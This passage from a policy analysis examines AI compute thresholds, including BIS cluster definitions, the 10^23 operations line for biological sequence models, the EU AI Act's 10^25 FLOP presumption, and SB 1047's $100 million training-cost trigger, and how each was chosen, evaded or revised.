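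The networking figure rose from 100 to 300 Gbit/s, again without a published reason. Data-centre network equipment commonly comes in speeds of 100, 200 and 400 Gbit/s, so 200 Gbit/s networks met the old condition of "over 100" but not the new one. Nvidia's standard servers used 200 Gbit/s adapters with the A100 and 400 Gbit/s adapters with the H100. BIS may therefore have wanted to limit the rule to clusters built for the newer generation, though this is also a guess.

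The change would work that way only if BIS measured each link separately. A server with eight 200 Gbit/s adapters can send 1,600 Gbit/s in total, far above either figure. Neither version of the definition specifies whether to count a single adapter or the whole machine. If the whole machine counts, the increase to 300 would have made almost no difference.

The higher networking figure narrowed the definition, but BIS also broadened it by dropping the requirement that the machines be in a single data centre.

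### Clusters split between sites

Under the original order, an owner could stay below the line by dividing its hardware between sites. Two data centres with 60,000 H100s each would have a combined speed of 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s in dense 16-bit arithmetic, but neither would count because each would have only half of that. The owner might do this without trying to avoid the rule, since it is often easier to find enough electricity for two medium-sized sites than for one large one.

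Splitting a cluster would have created a gap in the reporting rule for foreign customers of US cloud companies. That rule required both a large model and a qualifying cluster, so a foreign company could have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations across two smaller sites without triggering a report. A US developer would still have had to report such a model, because the 10^26 threshold for US developers counted operations wherever they took place.

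Training across sites was already possible when the order appeared. Google's report on Gemini, published in December 2023, described training the largest version on chips in several data centres. The order's condition that all machines be in one data centre was therefore out of date within weeks, and people familiar with Google's work could have known this when the order was drafted.

California's SB 1047 avoided the problem. The March 2024 version, as summarised in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), copied the order's figures of 100 Gbit/s and 10^20 operations per second but left out the single-data-centre condition. The bill used the definition for a different purpose, as it would have required cluster operators to verify the identity and business purpose of any customer using enough computing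 to train a model covered by the bill, keep records for seven years and be able to shut the cluster down quickly in an emergency.

The computing power a customer needs to reach 10^26 operations depends on how long they use it. At 40% utilisation, half of a 10^20 operations-per-second cluster would take 58 days, and a tenth of it would take 289 days. The committee's summary gives no time limit, so an operator would have had to guess which customers to check. The state's governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

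BIS's version was less clear than California's about clusters split between sites. In its explanation of the rule, BIS referred to machines connected by "networking" of over 300 Gbit/s, but the proposed regulation itself specified "data center networking". A company with two sites joined by fast fibre could have argued that it had two clusters, because the cable between the sites was a long-distance link and not data-centre networking.

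Distributed training also weakens the case for a minimum network speed. In November 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind described DiLoCo, a method in which separate groups of machines train copies of a model mostly on their own and only occasionally combine their results. In tests with eight groups, it matched ordinary training while exchanging 500 times less data. The models had at most 400 million parameters, so the tests did not show that the method would work for a run of 10^26 operations. If it did, machines could train a frontier model together over links far slower than 100 Gbit/s, and raising the minimum to 300 would have made the rule more likely to miss them.

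A regulator could respond by dropping the networking condition and adding up all the AI chips that one owner controls. This would be harder to evade, but it would also include companies that use their chips only to answer users' questions, not to train large models. When the order was written, most large training runs still depended on fast networks, so a networking condition was a reasonable way to exclude these companies. The single-site condition is harder to defend because it added little to the networking condition.

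### Comments and abandonment

BIS asked for comments on the thresholds by 11 October 2024. MIRI, the Center for Data Innovation and two industry associations, CCIA and SIIA, submitted comments but did not discuss the 10^20 figure or the change to 300 Gbit/s in the cluster definition.

The industry groups were more concerned about paperwork. CCIA (2024) and SIIA (2024) both thought BIS had underestimated the work involved and asked for reporting to be required once or twice a year instead of every quarter. CCIA also found it unclear what an owner had to do about a cluster it had already reported and still ran. Both groups wanted a consistent way of counting compute, based on principles from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. Those principles concern the total compute used to train a model, so they would not have settled which number format to use when measuring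 a cluster's speed.

The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, wanted BIS to replace compute thresholds with thresholds based on model performance, because a model trained with less compute can be more dangerous than one trained with more. This can't replace a cluster threshold, because hardware has no dangerous capabilities to test until someone trains or runs a model on it.

MIRI had the most to say about clusters. It thought questions about them fitted under two of the four topics BIS planned to ask about, but recommended adding a fifth to make the request explicit. It wanted owners to list the types and numbers of their chips, describe the connections between them and state how much of the cluster's time went to training. BIS could have used such an inventory to calculate a cluster's speed in any number format. MIRI also wanted information on cloud customers whose use fell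 below the reporting threshold, since some might be splitting up their work to avoid it.

BIS had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order, so it never had to decide between these suggestions. The January 2024 survey went to model developers, and the proposed rule mentions no similar survey of companies that only owned the hardware.

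## The 10^23 operations line for models trained on biological data

The executive order set a second model threshold, a thousand times lower than the first. Section 4.2(b) of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) applied the same reporting duty to any model trained with more than 10^23 operations "using primarily biological sequence data". A biological sequence is the order of the units in DNA, RNA or a protein, which biologists write as a string of letters. Models can learn from these strings much as chatbots learn from text. A protein language model learns to fill in missing amino acids (the building blocks of proteins) and can then help predict a protein's shape or propose proteins that don't exist in nature.

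A training run of 10^23 operations is small for a text model. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about three times as many operations. At the prices Heim and Koessler used, 10^23 operations would cost about $70,000.

### Why the line was lower

The order doesn't explain the figure, and the government seems never to have published a reason for it. The concern behind it is clearer, since section 4.4 deals with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, "with a particular focus on biological weapons". *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO Screening DNA Synthesis and Biorisk*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, describes how someone might misuse biological models to design new pathogens or toxins, or to alter a dangerous DNA sequence slightly so that a company that makes DNA to order would not recognise it.

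This explains why models trained on biological data had a separate threshold, but not why it was 10^23 operations. The order commissioned a National Academies study of how AI could increase biosecurity risks, including through models trained on biological data. It gave the Secretary of Defense 120 days to sign the contract for the study, so the White House chose the number before it had the study's findings.

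The most likely reason for the lower figure is that biological models were much smaller. Training leading ones such as Meta's ESM-2 had taken roughly 10^22 operations, according to Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*. A threshold of 10^23 was therefore up to ten times higher than most of them had used, comparable to the fivefold gap between the middle estimate for GPT-4 and 10^26. The drafters may have chosen both thresholds the same way, by picking a round number somewhat above the leading models.

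Alternatively, the drafters may have started from 10^26 and scaled it down. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that specialised biological tools need about a hundredth of the compute that general-purpose models do. Dividing by 100 gives 10^24, so the remaining factor of ten would have to reflect greater worry about biology. Nothing in the record favours either explanation.

### Which models crossed it

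At least one model was already above the threshold when Biden signed the order. xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein language model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap Research, has 100 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimated its training compute at 6 × 10^23 operations, six times the threshold. A preprint had described the model in July 2023, so the drafters could have known about it. They may have missed it or not minded, since an American reporting duty probably would not have applied to a Chinese laboratory.

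In July 2024 Heim and Koessler still counted one model above the biological line, while no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26 operations. Their count relied on Epoch AI's work and was slightly out of date, because the American start-up EvolutionaryScale had announced ESM3, a larger protein model, in June. Asimov Press' *Evo 2 Can Design Entire Genomes* indirectly puts ESM3's compute at about half that of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA that the nonprofit Arc Institute released in February 2025.

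NVIDIA's *arc / evo2-40b* lists 40 billion parameters and nearly 9 trillion DNA letters of training data for the largest version of Evo 2. If each letter counts as one token, the usual formula of six operations per parameter per token gives about 2.2 × 10^24 operations. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* reports several months of training on over 2,000 H100 chips, which could do that many operations in about a month at 40% utilisation.

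*Scaling Laws and Architectural Frontiers in Metagenomic Foundation Models* describes EDEN, a 2026 family of models trained on 9.7 trillion DNA letters from microbes. The largest has 28 billion parameters, so training it on all of the data would have taken about 1.6 × 10^24 operations.

| Model | Year | Training data | Training compute | Compared with 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2 (15 billion parameters) | 2022 | proteins | roughly 10^22 | below |
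| xTrimoPGLM-100B | 2023 | proteins | 6 × 10^23 | 6 times the line |
| ESM3 (largest version) | 2024 | proteins | about 10^24 | about 10 times |
| Evo 2 (7 billion) | 2025 | DNA | about 10^23 | on the line |
| Evo 2 (40 billion) | 2025 | DNA | 2.2 × 10^24 | 22 times |
| EDEN (28 billion) | 2026 | DNA | 1.6 × 10^24 | 16 times |

Whether the smaller Evo 2 model crosses the line depends on whether its parameter count is rounded. Arc trained it on 2.4 trillion tokens. With the 7 billion parameters in its name, the formula gives 1.01 × 10^23 operations, just over the line. But *C3P* (2026), which compares the training compute of several genome models, gives the model's true size as 6.5 billion parameters, which lowers the result to 9.4 × 10^22, just under the line.

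Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) pointed out that the original Evo had only 7 billion parameters, fewer than the tens of billions in the order's definition, despite its broad biological abilities. The interim test applied to "any model" above the compute line, so it probably overrode the size requirement, but the order doesn't settle the point.

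The threshold did not become outdated as quickly as the growth in compute had suggested it would. Epoch AI found that the compute used for biological models had grown eight- to tenfold a year, and counted more than a dozen models within a factor of ten of the threshold. At that pace, most of the leading models would soon have crossed it. However, *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, by Villalobos and Atanasov, used a larger dataset and found that growth was rapid from 2017 to 2021 and then slowed markedly. Evo 2 appeared 19 months after xTrimoPGLM and used less than four times as much compute, whereas eightfold annual growth would have meant about 27 times as much.

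### What "primarily" leaves out

Meta used more than 10^23 operations to train Galactica, a language model for science released in 2022, and the training data included protein and DNA databases. Epoch AI concluded that the biological threshold probably did not apply to Galactica, because most of its training data was text.

A larger general model could be trained on far more biological data without having to be reported. Epoch AI considered a model trained with 10^25 operations on about 10 trillion tokens. About 7 billion protein sequences are known, averaging perhaps 200 amino acids each, or about 1.4 trillion tokens in total. Even if a developer included all of them, biology would be only 14% of the training data. Training on the proteins would take about 1.4 × 10^24 operations, 14 times the biological threshold, but the developer would not have to report the model because the whole run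 would be below 10^26 operations.

The majority test also looks easy to evade. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) objects that developers could manipulate what counts as a biological model. Someone planning a run just above 10^23 operations could add text until biology made up less than half of the data. This would roughly double the computing bill, adding only about $70,000. Training an existing text model further on biological data would cost even less.

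A rule could instead count only the operations spent on biological data, whatever their share of the total. It would cover Epoch AI's example, but also any 10^25 model with just 1% biological data, including many general models whose developers had no particular interest in biology. The word "primarily" excludes those models, but it also excludes models trained on a great deal of biological data among other things.

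The word "sequence" further limits which models the threshold covers. The US AI Safety Institute's definition of chemical and biological models, quoted by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024), was broader and included models of molecular structures and tools for designing small molecules. Some toxins are small molecules, so a model trained on chemical structures could help design them without being subject to the order's threshold.

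### Whether compute indicates danger in biology

There is decent evidence that scale improves these models. xTrimoPGLM outperformed ESM-2 on most benchmark tasks. EDEN's developers compared three model designs at several sizes and found that the Transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, learned biology best as model size increased. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* reports that Evo 2 generates genome-length sequences that look more natural and coherent than those from earlier methods. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* treats Evo 2 as a sign that more capable models could help people develop new pathogens.

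But compute seems to be a weaker guide for biological models than for language models. EDEN's developers found that the quality and diversity of the data mattered as much as model size. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a 2026 survey of 1,196 models, concluded that progress depends more on data than on compute, and that compute might matter even less for misuse.

Leaving viral proteins out of ESM3's training data made it noticeably worse at tasks involving viruses. Two models with the same training compute can therefore differ in the ability that worried the White House. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that even with this filtering, red-teamers got ESM3 to reconstruct known hazardous proteins from partial information in a large fraction of attempts.

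The line also missed some of the most widely used models. Epoch AI found that the best protein language models take about ten times as much compute as specialised tools such as AlphaFold. Asimov Press' comparison with Evo 2 implies that AlphaFold took about 1.5 × 10^22 operations, well below the threshold. Developers had built 253 of the models in the 2026 survey by further training an existing one, and 58 of those started from ESM-2, which was also below the threshold. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* warned that reporting rules designed around high-compute chatbots might do little about biological tools, a problem the order's lower number was meant to address.

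Lowering the threshold further would have brought more university laboratories under the order. Heim and Koessler doubted that compute thresholds made sense for specialised biological tools, partly because research on how such tools scale was limited and partly because so many people could afford to train them. Universities produce most of the publicly documented models, and $70,000 is within reach of a well-funded laboratory. The order placed the duty on "companies", but Commerce's 2024 proposed rule defined a company broadly enough to include academic institutions. The official's promise that the order would not affect professors was therefore much more likely to hold for the 10^26 threshold than for the 10^23 one.

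The strongest argument for the line is that hardly anyone was checking these models for risks. Epoch AI found documented risk assessments for only 2.5% of the models in its survey, and most of those were for leading general-purpose language models. A biological model also can't refuse a harmful request as a chatbot can, so safety depends largely on who has access to it and what data it was trained on. As with 10^26, a rough threshold was good enough for a light reporting duty, and the government would have learned something from the answers.

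General models now do some of the same work. Pannu (2025) told Congress that the best language models outperformed most human experts on a benchmark of tasks such as designing DNA fragments and managing laboratory robots. Developers can also connect a language model to specialised biological software, and neither model's training compute measures what the two can do together.

### What happened to the figure

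The regulation Commerce proposed in 2024 covered only training runs above 10^26 operations. In the accompanying explanation in the Federal Register, Commerce left the 10^23 biological models to "a separate survey". There is no public sign that it sent one before President Trump revoked the order four months later.

American policy on AI and biology then turned to other controls. On 15 January 2025, five days before the revocation, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced export restrictions on certain laboratory instruments in *Commerce Implements New Controls to Address National Security Risks Related to Biotechnology* (2025). One worry, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Laboratory Instruments to Address Biotech Risks*, was that other countries could use data from the instruments to train AI for military purposes, possibly including biological weapons.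 The rule is meant to control the supply of data, an approach that fits the later evidence better than a compute threshold does.

The Trump administration kept a different part of Biden's biosecurity policy. The 2023 order had told agencies to require the researchers they fund to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen purchases. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* notes that Executive Order 14292 renewed this requirement and that Trump's AI Action Plan called for enforcing it. The British government published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024, also without a compute threshold.

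No later rule seems to have kept the biological line. The state laws that reused 10^26 left it out, and the EU's 10^23 figure concerns general-purpose models, not biology. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 includes classified benchmarking, but it is voluntary. Developers may choose to give the government 30 days to review a covered model before release, according to *Five Things* (2026) in the newsletter mattsbiodefense.

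## The EU's presumption of systemic risk at 10^25 FLOP

The American thresholds only triggered reports, and they lasted less than fifteen months. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is still law and brings heavier duties. An openly released model that reaches it also loses its exemption from most of the rules for general-purpose models.

The EU drafted most of its AI Act without a compute threshold. The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI by its use, with strict rules for software that screens job applicants, for example. This approach was a poor fit for models with many possible uses. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to impose duties on all foundation models, which are general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, that other companies build on. Compute thresholds entered the debate late, according to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a legislative history written soon after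 negotiators agreed on the Act.

### Three tiers and a deadlock

In autumn 2023, Spain held the rotating presidency of the Council, where national governments sit, so it led the negotiations for the member states. It circulated a three-tier plan for a meeting with the Parliament and Commission on 24 October. European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a statement from an industry association and three AI companies, described the tiers. All foundation models would face transparency rules. "Very capable" ones, identified by their training compute, would face additional requirements. The third tier would cover widely used systems, identified by their number of business or retail users.

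Agreement looked close. Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* reported that the Parliament had given up its demand for the same duties on every foundation model, and that the stricter rules would mainly affect leading companies from outside Europe. Spain presented a draft on 5 November. According to Bareis (2023), the talks stalled five days later because Germany, France and Italy refused to accept tighter regulation of foundation models. They wanted codes of conduct instead, and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reported that they didn't want penalties at the start.

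On 19 November the Commission circulated a compromise that kept a stricter upper tier but gave codes of practice a role in it. The sides still disagreed widely on 1 December, when Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre on foundation models, summarised their positions. Mistral, a French developer, had complained loudly about the burden of the rules, while an alliance of small European technology firms wanted requirements for the large models they depended on.

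The 6 December draft contained the 10^25 figure, and negotiators provisionally agreed on the model rules during the first part of their final session, according to Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023). France and Germany did not secure the self-regulation they wanted, but they did get a threshold that hardly any model exceeded.

That draft also contains traces of a second numerical threshold. Point (b) of its classification rule covered models with capabilities or impact equivalent to "those of points a) and b)", which makes sense only if an earlier version had another criterion there. The missing criterion was probably commercial reach. An annex presumed that a model had a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to it, and this item has a stray number in it, as if someone had pasted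 it in from elsewhere. If commercial reach was the missing criterion, Spain's third tier had been reduced to one item on a list of things to consider, and compute was the only automatic test left.

### The other values on the table

Negotiators discussed thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26 FLOP, according to *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), a memo the think tank The Future Society wrote for the final talks. The lowest was about a three-hundredth of GPT-3's training compute. The think tank estimated how many commercial models each of the three highest thresholds would cover, and how much it would cost to build and check one such model.

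| Threshold | Models above it | Companies | Investment to build one model | Compliance cost as a share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 10 | 6 | €61 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | 2 | 2 | €234 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 | 0 | 0 | €2.0 billion | 0.07% |

The estimated compliance costs are roughly €0.8 million for a model at 10^24 FLOP and €1 million for one at 10^25. These estimates are for the Parliament's stricter June 2023 rules, so they are probably high for the rules that passed. The Future Society concluded that the EU could safely impose stricter duties from 10^24 upwards. Its estimates support that conclusion on cost, provided a developer really has to invest €61 million. Most of that sum is a year's salaries for a staff the size of OpenAI's model team, and a smaller company would find the same compliance costs harder to pay.

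*Position Paper AI Act Trilogue*, from RCG, a group that studies global catastrophic risks, also proposed 10^24 FLOP. RCG counted seven models above that level and thought a lower threshold would be harder to enforce and would include models that pose less risk. It expected better algorithms to lower the threshold later and a better understanding of existing models to raise it.

Others wanted no compute threshold at all. Google's October 2023 lobbying paper, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*, argued that compute tracks capability only if the architecture, training algorithm and data stay the same. It added that two models trained with equal compute can differ greatly in safety if only one developer tests its model and cleans its data. Google preferred performance tests, which it compared to crash tests for cars. But it conceded that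 nobody had yet established suitable tests, and it wanted voluntary codes to define them, so nobody could have used them in 2023 to determine which models the law covered.

The European AI Forum went further and denied any correlation between compute and capability, which the scaling research contradicts. It was right that a fixed figure would need constant updating. It proposed replacing the compute test with one based on openness, under which developers who published their models and documentation would have no further duties, while closed models would need outside testing and audits. This would reward transparency, but publishing a dangerous model doesn't reduce the danger.

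The Stanford centre wanted two tiers separated by impact on society, measured by, for example, the number of paying customers or of applications built on a model. It proposed no threshold value and would have left that choice to the AI Office, the Commission's new regulator for these models. Impact is more closely related to systemic risk than compute is, but a model's user numbers are not known until after its release.

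### The reason the Commission gave

The Commission explained the 10^25 threshold twice in the days after the deal, and the explanations don't quite agree. At a press briefing on 11 December, officials indicated that they had chosen the criterion to include important generative models, and that there had been no discussion of whether it applied to existing ones. Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply with strictest AI Act*, which drew on TechCrunch's account of the briefing, quotes them as saying that "the rules were not written with certain companies in mind". Developers would have to work out for themselves whether they were covered.

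The next day the European Commission named the models in *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023), the German edition of its questions and answers on the Act. It justified 10^25 by saying that the threshold captured the most advanced general-purpose models of the time, namely OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google DeepMind's Gemini. It considered extra duties appropriate for models above the threshold because their capabilities were not yet understood well enough and they might pose systemic risks.

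The negotiators chose the number to capture frontier models, so they very likely asked which models those were. The Future Society wrote them a memo that counted the models above each value. The officials may have meant only that lawmakers had not formally decided any company's status, or they may have wanted to avoid the impression that Europe was targeting American firms.

The written answer is still much more than the US government published about 10^26. It gives a reason that outsiders can check, and it came from an institution that took part in the talks. It explains why the threshold had to be low enough to include GPT-4, but not why it wasn't lower, since the argument from ignorance would also have applied to many models below 10^25.

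### Why a tenth of the American figure

The simplest explanation is that the EU chose 10^25 so that its upper tier would include at least one existing model. The draft defined high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities "recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models, so a presumption that excluded the most advanced existing model would have contradicted that definition. In December 2023, no known model was above 10^26. The Future Society put GPT-4 at about 2.1 × 10^25, so 10^25 was the highest power of ten that would include it.

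Politics probably explains why the threshold wasn't lower. A threshold of 10^24 would have added models from companies including Anthropic, Baidu, Google and Microsoft, and it would have been easier for Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha to reach. Their governments were resisting binding rules. The only candidates at 10^25, including Gemini, belonged to American companies. This explanation is an inference, because no public document records such a bargain, but it fits the sequence of events well. ANSA's *EU reaches historic agreement for world's first AI rules* (2023) reported that Germany, France and to some degree Italy would have preferred to water the rules down to a code of conduct.

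The negotiators knew about the American figure because Biden had already signed the order. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* also points to the July 2023 paper that used 10^26 as an example, but says it is unclear how the lower European value relates to that figure. The US and the EU took the method from the same debate, but only the EU meant its threshold to cover existing models.

The EU's threshold left little margin for error. If GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train, it was just over twice the threshold. If it took about 4 × 10^24, the low end of the plausible range, the presumption would not have applied to GPT-4, the main model it was meant to cover.

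### How Article 51 works

*Article 51*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, sets out two ways for a general-purpose model to be classified as posing systemic risk. A model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes above the compute threshold, or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can include arguments that the model, "exceptionally" and because of its specific characteristics, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds them unconvincing, the model is still classified as posing systemic risk. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* compares this to the EU's Digital Markets Act, which lets large platforms argue that they are not "gatekeepers", as Microsoft did for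 Bing and Apple for iMessage. It suggests that lawmakers included the right to contest the classification because they knew so little about the risks. The rule can therefore still work when a harmless model crosses the threshold, though the developer has to prove that the model is harmless.

Designation covers models that pose systemic risk despite falling below the threshold. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, lists factors to consider, such as the data used, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. This power could have covered GPT-4 even if its compute had been below 10^25. Designation is slower than the presumption because someone has to assess each model individually.

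The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months. The December 2023 draft said only that the Commission "is empowered" to amend the threshold, but the final Article 51 says that it "shall" do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Recital 111 calls 10^25 an "initial threshold" and says it should be adjusted over time.

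That duty matters because the definition shifts as the best models improve, while the compute threshold stays fixed. A model that matches the best models of 2023 may be far from the best in 2026, yet training it with 10^25 operations would still trigger the presumption. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* criticized the definitions of high-impact capabilities and systemic risk as circular, since each relies on the other, and predicted that this would encourage developers to contest their classification.

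### Too high, or too low

In *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, Hacker (2023) asked the Commission to lower the threshold to 10^24 FLOP by delegated act, which would have added GPT-3.5, Claude and Bard, all already on the market. His main concern was that models below the threshold would have only transparency and copyright duties, which he called "extremely toothless", even though he thought smaller models could also help with malware or biological or chemical terrorism. For open models, he suggested a ban on releasing the weights of highly capable ones at around 10^23 FLOP.

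His cost argument was sound, because he relied on The Future Society's figure of roughly 1% of development costs. The claim that models at 10^24 already showed systemic risks needed more support than he gave it. The delegated act would also have been legally awkward, because under the final text the Commission amends the threshold to keep up with the state of the art, and GPT-3.5 was no longer the state of the art. Someone who believes that ordinary chatbots need safety duties disagrees with the definition itself, which only new legislation could change.

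Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, took nearly the opposite view in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* in March 2024. He estimated that 10^25 operations on H100 chips would cost $6.9 million, almost the same as Heim and Koessler's figure. He multiplied this by 1.5 to allow for bugs and failed runs, which gave $10.4 million, compared with $104 million for 10^26. Very few companies had spent $100 million on one training run, but many had spent more than $10 million, and he guessed that Mistral was among them. He predicted that the EU would regulate far more companies and systems than it had expected.

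Clark's estimate of $10.4 million and The Future Society's of €234 million are for the same amount of training. Clark priced rented chips, while The Future Society counted the purchase of the whole cluster and a year of salaries. Clark's figure is a better guide to who could reach the threshold, since a company that already has staff and rents its computing pays only the smaller sum. Anyone in Brussels who relied on the larger figure could easily have expected the upper tier to remain limited to two or three companies.

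### How many models are above the line

In December 2023, estimates of how many models exceeded the threshold ranged from one to about four. Verdict reported experts as saying that only GPT-4 did, and The Future Society added a model from Inflection AI, marked "to be confirmed". The doubt was understandable because Inflection had announced that it trained its latest model with about 10^25 FLOP, the same value that a model had to exceed.

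On 1 August 2024, the day the Act entered into force, Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (2024) counted eight models above the threshold. By June 2025, two months before the duties began to apply, Epoch AI had identified more than 30, with roughly two new ones appearing each month during 2024. These counts rely on estimates for companies that don't publish their training compute, so models near the threshold could be misclassified.

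Clark was therefore right about models, but he may have been less right about companies. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* still described the developers as "a handful" in early 2025. The same few companies kept releasing new models.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast with 90% confidence that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. They projected total training compute and divided it among models of different sizes using the pattern in past data. They expected the number of new models above the threshold to grow every year.

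Starting from 30 models in mid-2025, reaching the lower end of that range would take about 1.7 new models a month, and reaching the upper end about 6.6. At the 2024 pace of two a month, the total would be around 66 by December 2026 and 114 at the end of 2028. The lower end is therefore possible without any acceleration, but the upper end would require an average pace more than three times that of 2024. The method's weak point is its assumption that developers will keep dividing their compute as they have in the past. If they put more of it into a few giant training runs, or into running models after training, fewer models will exceed the threshold than total spending suggests.

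Kumar and Manning also tried a relative threshold, covering any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast was that it would cover only 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. Such a rule would be closer to the Act's definition of the most advanced models, but whether a developer was covered could depend on what a competitor had trained.

### Pressure to move it

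By mid-2025 industry lobbyists were asking the EU to raise the threshold, arguing that 10^25 was too blunt and covered too many models. The Commission's own explanations of the threshold give them a good argument. Its 2025 questions and answers describe the threshold as a way to "single out the most advanced models", and 30 models can't all be the most advanced. In December 2023 the Commission's reason for imposing extra duties on models above 10^25 was that nobody understood them well enough. By that reasoning, the case for regulating a GPT-4-class model weakens as people gain experience with such models, which is the upward pressure on the threshold that RCG had described.

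In early 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek drew wide notice with R1, a reasoning model built on its V3 model, which was trained with less compute than the threshold. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, told the legal news service Out-Law that large numbers of models were probably above the threshold, but that DeepSeek had shown developers could reach frontier capabilities with less compute.

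Addressing both problems would require moving the threshold in opposite directions. A higher threshold would exempt models that are no longer at the frontier, but DeepSeek's model would fall even further below it. A threshold low enough to cover DeepSeek's model would also cover many older and weaker models. Adding a capability test would address both problems better than changing the number, and Article 51 already allows the Commission to supplement the threshold with benchmarks. The Commission's 2025 questions and answers also mention possible additional thresholds. In the meantime, the Commission can designate a model like DeepSeek's individually.

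Raising the threshold to the American figure of 10^26 FLOP looks harder to justify now than it did in 2025. The presumption would no longer apply to most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier and would clearly meet the definition the threshold is meant to approximate. A smaller increase, perhaps to 3 × 10^25, would remove some older models from the presumption with less risk of removing the newest ones, but nobody seems to have published the evidence needed to choose that value.

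The Commission's July 2025 guidelines explained how to count training compute without changing the threshold. The Digital Omnibus amended other parts of the Act but not Article 51, and the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP.

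## The $100 million training-cost trigger in California's SB 1047

California's legislators combined a compute threshold with a cost threshold, whereas the EU used compute alone to pick out its upper tier of models. SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced on 7 February 2024, would have made developers of the largest models publish a safety protocol, test for catastrophic risks, hire outside auditors every year and keep the ability to shut a model down. The final version covered a new model only if training it took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing.

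The compute figure, 10^26 operations, came from Biden's executive order, and the dollar figure started as an estimate of what that much compute would cost. On the day of the bill's launch, Senator Scott Wiener's office wrote in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence* that a system at that level "would cost over $100,000,000 to train". The July 2023 paper that had used 10^26 as an example gave nearly the same price in a footnote. Wiener most likely turned this estimate into a legal test four months after the launch, though that is an inference.

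### How the definition changed

The early versions had no cost test. According to California's Senate Judiciary Committee (2024), the March text covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model that could reasonably be expected to perform about as well on common benchmarks. By June, the second test compared a model's performance with that of a model trained on that much compute "in 2024", according to deleted wording in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

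This performance test addressed the main weakness of a compute threshold, which is that better algorithms can produce an equally capable model with less compute. The bill would still have covered a model that matched one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, even if it used only a tenth as many. But no model publicly known at the time had been trained with 10^26 operations, so a developer would have had to compare its model with one that might not exist.

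On 5 June Wiener removed the performance test and added the cost test. He changed the rules for fine-tuned models (existing models that someone trains further) three times over the summer.

| Version | New models | When a fine-tuned model became the fine-tuner's responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | over 10^26 operations, or similar expected performance | no threshold |
| 5 June | over 10^26 operations and over $100 million | over 25% of the original model's compute |
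| Late June | same, but an agency could change the compute figure from 2027 | at least 3 × 10^25 operations |
| August | same | at least 3 × 10^25 operations and over $10 million |

Wiener announced the cost test at a town hall, where he said he wanted the bill to be "light touch", according to Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) told two of the bill's main opponents that his commitment not to cover startups by accident had led to adding the test. The compute threshold already excluded every startup's existing models, so the cost test mattered mostly for the future, when cheaper computing would let smaller companies train models with 10^26 operations.

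Andreessen Horowitz's reply, a16z (2024), called the $100 million threshold "largely meaningless" because many AI startups had raised more than that to train their models. Money raised is a poor comparison because it pays for staff, data, experiments and several models, while the bill counted only the cost of computing for one. But Wiener's assurance that the bill covered "only large labs, not startups" was also too strong, since a startup with enough money could train a model large enough to be covered. Inflection AI was a startup, and its planned cluster of 22,000 H100s could have reached 10^26 operations in about four and a half months at 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic.

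### What 10^26 operations cost

The cost of the computing depends on the price of an hour on one chip and on how much work the chip does in that hour:

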